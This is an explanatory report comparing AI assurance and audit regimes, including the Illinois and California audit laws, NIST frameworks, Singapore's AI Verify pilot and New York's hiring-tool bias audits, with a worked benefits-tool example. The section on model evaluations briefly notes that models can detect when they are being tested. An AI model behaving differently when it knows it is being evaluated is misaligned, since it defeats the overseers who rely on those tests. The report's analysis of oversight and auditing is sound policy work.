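The rules on independence are harder to apply. Anthropic might, for example, want Accenture, which already evaluates its models for a fee, to do its Illinois audit as well. Neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Illinois General Assembly did not define the term. This rule would presumably exclude an auditor that owned shares in Anthropic. It is less clear that it would exclude Accenture for depending so heavily on Claude in its own business. The Act allows fees as long as they do not depend on the audit's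 result.

California's rules look stricter on this point. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an auditor has any operational dependence on the company it assesses, so Accenture's use of Claude Code would probably count against it. AB 1405 also bars audits by anyone whose business relationship with the client could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

In all these systems, the company chooses its auditor. An Illinois developer has to hire one every year, and the Act does not stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. A minimum term of several years would help, as would requiring the company to explain publicly why it changed auditors.

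Companies have also had some influence on the rules. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, later amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, by clarifying the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. It is reasonable to consult developers, since they know best what an audit might expose, but Anthropic still helped shape the terms on which it will be audited.

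A qualified, independent auditor can also assess the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most serious risks, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. The Illinois law could have the same problem as New York's, since a developer can pass by following an undemanding framework.

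*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would at least make differences in rigour visible. They run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In the example of the monitoring gap, an auditor near the bottom of the scale might read two weeks of logs that the company had selected and notice nothing wrong. An auditor at the top would need a way to detect missing logs without relying on the company.

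The level describes how thorough the audit was, so a company could do badly in an AAL-4 audit. The level would still help people compare the six audits under the accord, which might range from a short visit to months of work inside a company. Neither the December commitments nor the Illinois Act uses the levels. California's agency could adopt something like them, because SB 813 requires it to consider existing standards and frameworks when writing its criteria.

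## How the cases compare with each other and with other frameworks

Auditors under the White House Accord will assess a company's controls, while SMIRK's developers assessed one component in a simulator. Both count as assurance, so anyone relying on an assessment needs to know what kind it was.

| Case | What it judges | Evidence | Who judges | Written argument? | Renewal | Who can refuse approval |
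|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Hazards in one type of aircraft | Engineers' reports and service history | The manufacturer, the ministry's project team and an adviser | Yes | Written once, over four years | The ministry |
| SMIRK | One component in a simulator | Tests, data and development records | The project's own partners | Yes | Published once | Nobody, as it was a demonstration |
| BIG argument | The ethics of a system, its setting and its model | Tests and the views of affected groups | The developer, with those groups | Yes | Monitoring in use, with no fixed date | The affected groups, in principle |
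| Driverless cars (Waymo) | Each software release | Simulations, hazard analyses and crash records | Company staff, with an outside audit of the safety case programme | Yes, by the company's choice | Every release | Waymo's Safety Board, or a state that controls permits |
| Carnegie Mellon reviews | One tool and the project behind it | Interviews, plus data and documents if available | Assessors from outside the project | No | No fixed interval | Only the organisation itself |
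| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | A sample of records and practices | A certifier | No | Yearly visits and a new certificate every three years | The certifier, for the certificate only |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Catastrophic risk from its models | Tests, monitoring and company practice | Anthropic, with outside reviews | Yes, in a form Anthropic chooses | About every six months | Anthropic |
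| OpenAI's assessments | Training runs and new models | Training records, tests and monitoring | OpenAI, with four assessors examining parts | Not yet a full safety case | Before staff use and before release | OpenAI |
| White House Accord and Illinois law | A company's controls and, in Illinois, whether it kept its promises | Company materials | An auditor the company hires | No | Yearly in Illinois, unspecified in the accord | The company's board |

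The most important difference in the table is probably whether an outsider can keep the system out of use. In seven of the nine cases, no outsider can, whatever the assessment finds. The exceptions are the Ministry of Defence, which was responsible for the Nimrod fleet, and the American states that control permits for driverless cars. A certifier can withhold a certificate, but the vendor can still sell the product, although notified bodies will be able to block some products once the EU's high-risk rules apply. If nobody has to act on a finding, it protects people only when bad publicity, a customer or a court puts pressure on the company.

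The cases also rarely combine a written argument with outside judges. Certifiers and the future Illinois auditors are outsiders, but they check a company against a list of requirements or its own promises. Waymo and Anthropic write an argument and judge for themselves whether it is good enough. A list is quicker to check and makes companies easier to compare, while an argument shows whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Nimrod had both a written argument and people outside the manufacturer who could reject it, but the arrangement failed because those people did not read the argument properly.

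The timing of renewals also differs. Waymo and OpenAI tie their reviews to new versions, whereas certifiers visit once a year. A yearly visit is better for checking an organisation's routines than its software, which usually changes much faster. Neither arrangement helps much when the change happens outside the product, as with the hospital's new intake form, unless someone monitors the results.

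### Model evaluations

A model evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. It usually produces a score, which makes evaluations easy to repeat and compare. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Exclusive data should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions.

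Testing a model does not assess anything around it. A model used in two hospitals will have the same score even if staff check every output in one and none in the other. The general limits of testing, such as small samples and models that can detect when they are being tested, also apply.

### NIST's risk management framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant to help organisations of any size and sector manage the risks of AI. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. For a particular system, "map" means understanding the context and the risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST also publishes a playbook of suggestions, such as protecting whistleblowers, setting the frequency of audits and testing the plan for responding to incidents.

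The framework's output is an organisation's own set of policies and risk records. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and can use as much of it as they like. This flexibility is also a weakness, because two companies can both say they follow the framework when one has done far more work than the other, and neither needs an outsider to confirm it.

It also leaves much of the engineering to the user. In MITRE's *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) value the framework but say that people also need a repeatable engineering process. Theirs has four steps: discover what needs assurance, rank the risks, evaluate them and manage them. The results go into an assurance plan that stays with the system for its whole life.

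MITRE tried the process on five systems. The most detailed example is a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures their vital signs with a camera and files the readings. The team worried most that the robot would confuse two patients or get lost. It redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures, and added a separate positioning system. It then identified 58 risks in the completed robot and tested it offline, in simulation, on the hardware and with people. The results indicated that the risks were adequately controlled. The team planned how to monitor and update the robot in service but did not carry out the plans, so the pilot does not show whether the assurance would have lasted.

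NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The picture published with the draft shows the same four functions.

The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* relies on an item about human oversight of AI, which version 1.0 places in a category on workforce diversity and inclusion. If NIST has cut that category, the item needs a new place, and users may want to check whether it has one.

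### Algorithmic impact assessments

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation tries to work out whom a system could harm and what to do about it, usually before putting the system into use. The output is a document, sometimes with a risk rating that triggers extra safeguards. These assessments suit decisions by public bodies, where the people affected often cannot choose another provider.

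Frameworks commonly cover the right to challenge a decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, says that using AI should not limit people's usual review rights. It distinguishes merits review, which covers whether a decision was the correct or preferable one, from judicial review, which covers only whether it was legal. Merits review is usually more useful to someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI tool.

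The assessment is largely a forecast, often written by the organisation that wants to use the system. It may contain no tests, and its writers can fail to imagine some harms. Feedback from people who use the system or are subject to its decisions helps reveal harms they missed. The EU data protection supervisor's checklist on human intervention in automated decisions (EDPS, 2026) includes accessible ways to appeal, records of how often operators disagree, and a process for using feedback to update the system.

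### How AI Verify joins process checks to tests

Singapore's AI Verify is closer to integrated assurance. It is meant to help a company show that its AI is trustworthy, and it produces a report that contains both test results and checks on the company's processes. The government launched it in May 2022. It now belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

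The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and the evidence a company should have. For transparency, one outcome is that users receive clear information about a system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

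For traditional AI, the software also runs technical tests on fairness, explainability and robustness, while the process checks cover all 11 principles (Data Protection Report). The tests are "black-box", meaning they compare a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models.

The current framework has 106 process checks, of which 89 fall under the eight principles with no technical test for traditional AI. For those principles, a reader mostly learns what the company has documented. In the transparency example, a company could have an excellent policy and still leave its customers confused. The report format does at least show the gaps a company admits. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) lists the criteria that an imaginary company has not fully met and explains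 what it should review.

AI Verify differs from an assurance case mainly in having no step for writing an argument that connects the two kinds of evidence. If a company has a sound fairness policy and its model gets good fairness scores on old data, someone still has to explain why those results should hold for next year's customers.

A company can run AI Verify on itself or hire an outsider, so a reader should check who did the assessment. The framework also has a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, and the *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist 1.24* (2024) matches its checks to NIST's categories. These mappings save companies from collecting the same records several times, but matching headings do not mean that two frameworks require equally good evidence.

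### What Singapore's pilot found

In February 2025, the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries. Twelve were for internal users and five for external users, and most had a human involved in the process.

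According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, deciding what to test was difficult. Most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in applications for outside users. They mainly wrote test cases for their own applications, and many added attacks or simulations of unusual situations.

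The two most common ways to mark the results were human review and a second language model acting as a judge. Human review alone would be too slow for large numbers of tests, but the foundation warns that model judges need careful design and comparison with human markers. It also recommends testing the steps inside an application. If a hospital chatbot searches a set of documents and then summarises them, a wrong answer could come from either step, and the final text may not show which.

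These are useful lessons about testing, but the pilot provides little evidence about integrated assurance. Its ground rules limited it to technical testing, "not process compliance", so the organisation behind AI Verify left out the process half of its own approach. The main findings concern how to test, not how often the applications failed or whether testing made them safer. The pilot was still more realistic than SMIRK's exercise, because its rules required an outside tester and an application that was live or intended to go live.

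A follow-up scheme, the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), has the same limit. Participants publish some details of their methods, but the results stay confidential between the tester and the client, and IMDA issues no certificate. A hospital buying a tool tested in the sandbox would have to ask the vendor for the results.

Pilot participants also wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system, and a way to accredit testing firms. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026, due to begin by the third quarter (Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026)). Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's competence, finances and standing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the assessment excludes "process or audit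 governance", so this scheme too is limited to technical testing.

### New York's audit of one statistic

New York City took almost the opposite approach from AI Verify by building its audits around a single statistic. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

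The statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

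Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a practice disadvantages a group, so the 0.6 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer satisfies its audit requirement by publishing the 0.6. Other laws may still forbid the discrimination. Illinois, for example, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

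A tool can have a good ratio without being good at choosing staff. For example, a tool that selected people by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1. The required statistics also leave out age and disability, which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring.

The ratio can be misleading even for sex and race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio for the disadvantaged group is 0.6 in both cases. If the auditor combines the jobs, the totals are 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1. In its guidance, the city appears to tell auditors to combine data this way across jobs and even employers, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026).

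Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. The tool also selected ten of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the real ratio would be 52/150 divided by 0.5, or about 0.69. When they allowed for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below four-fifths.

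Auditors see some of these problems themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who write from an auditing firm, list data reliability among their concerns in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access a tool and what evidence to collect (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

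### Few audits and weak enforcement

Most employers seem to publish nothing. In a 2024 study of 391 employers, Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, figures that Gerchick and colleagues repeat in their review. The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance", because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

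The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The published ratios may come from the fairer tools, because an employer with a low ratio has a good reason to decide that the law does not apply to its tool. A fifth of the ratios had missing information.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. The city kept no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

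The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 and published the results in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, compared with the one the department had found.

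According to the Comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

One advantage of the law over Singapore's sandbox is that outsiders can read the results. Researchers could find the problems with missing data only because some employers had published their figures.

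### One benefits tool under each framework

Suppose a city uses an AI tool to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The tool handles 20,000 applications a year and is right 96% of the time, judged against past decisions by experienced staff. If half of its 800 mistakes are wrongful refusals, 400 eligible people a year go without the money, and the refusal letter offers them no way to appeal.

| Framework | What the city would probably find | What it could miss |
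|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The 96% accuracy, and perhaps the kinds of application that the tool gets wrong | The lack of an appeal, which does not affect the score |
| NIST's framework | The lack of an appeal, if staff apply the items about appeals | Its own failure to apply those items, since no outsider has to check |
| Impact assessment | The lack of an appeal, before the tool goes live | Mistakes that nobody predicted |
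| AI Verify | Different results for different groups, and gaps in human oversight | Whether the oversight on paper helps anyone who receives a refusal |
| An audit like New York's | Different approval rates by sex or race | Both the wrongful refusals and the lack of an appeal |
| Integrated assurance | The lack of an appeal, and the doubt it casts on the accuracy figure | Problems that nobody thought to include in the argument |

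NIST's framework addresses this fault fairly explicitly. One item, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, requires ways for users and affected communities to "report problems and appeal system outcomes". Another covers appeals and overrides after deployment. But a city could adopt only the parts about accuracy and still say it uses the framework.

Integrated assurance connects the 96% test result to the missing appeal route. Suppose past staff often refused eligible people with irregular incomes. If the tool copies those refusals, the test counts them as correct, so the 96% is too high. Successful appeals would expose the pattern, but nobody can appeal. The missing appeal route is therefore a defeater for the test result as well as an injustice to the applicants. A city that ran a model evaluation and an impact assessment separately could complete both without noticing this connection.

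Accuracy would still matter if there were an appeal route. If a quarter of the 400 people appealed and won, 300 would still go without their money. But a city does not need an integrated review to find the most urgent problem, which is the missing appeal route. The impact assessment could reveal it in an afternoon, so a city that can afford only one of these exercises should probably start with that one.

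### What integration costs

An integrated review would probably take even longer than the AstraZeneca audit, which included no technical tests. Robbins and colleagues report from their pilots that the process needs extensive communication between developers, assessors and others with a stake in the system, who have different priorities and use different terms. They also found that an assessor can stop after any step and still have something useful. For the benefits tool, a list of what needs assurance might be enough to delay the launch.

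Access is a harder problem because an integrated assessor needs the model, the company's records and conversations with its staff. Assessors often get only some of these. Kim and colleagues had interviews but no data. Singapore's testers had access to applications and were not asked to examine the companies. An assessor in either position should state which claims they could not check, because readers may otherwise assume that an "integrated" review covered everything.

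Few people can test a language model, audit a management system and judge whether a benefits rule is fair, so assurance needs a team. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without experts or large budgets. His complaint is about technical testing alone. Accreditation schemes tend to cover one part of assurance, such as testing in Singapore or management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Somebody still has to judge whether the parts fit together, and it isn't obvious who is qualified.

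The last problem comes from combining the scores into one verdict. Suppose an assessor gives the benefits tool 9 out of 10 each for testing, process and governance, and 1 out of 10 for appeals. The average is 7, which sounds acceptable. Using the lowest score, as the Carnegie Mellon method does, avoids this but penalizes minor gaps heavily. Publishing the separate scores with the overall verdict would help, as long as each serious weakness is also described plainly. Here, the report should state that 400 eligible people a year may receive a refusal they cannot challenge, and name the official who accepted this risk.
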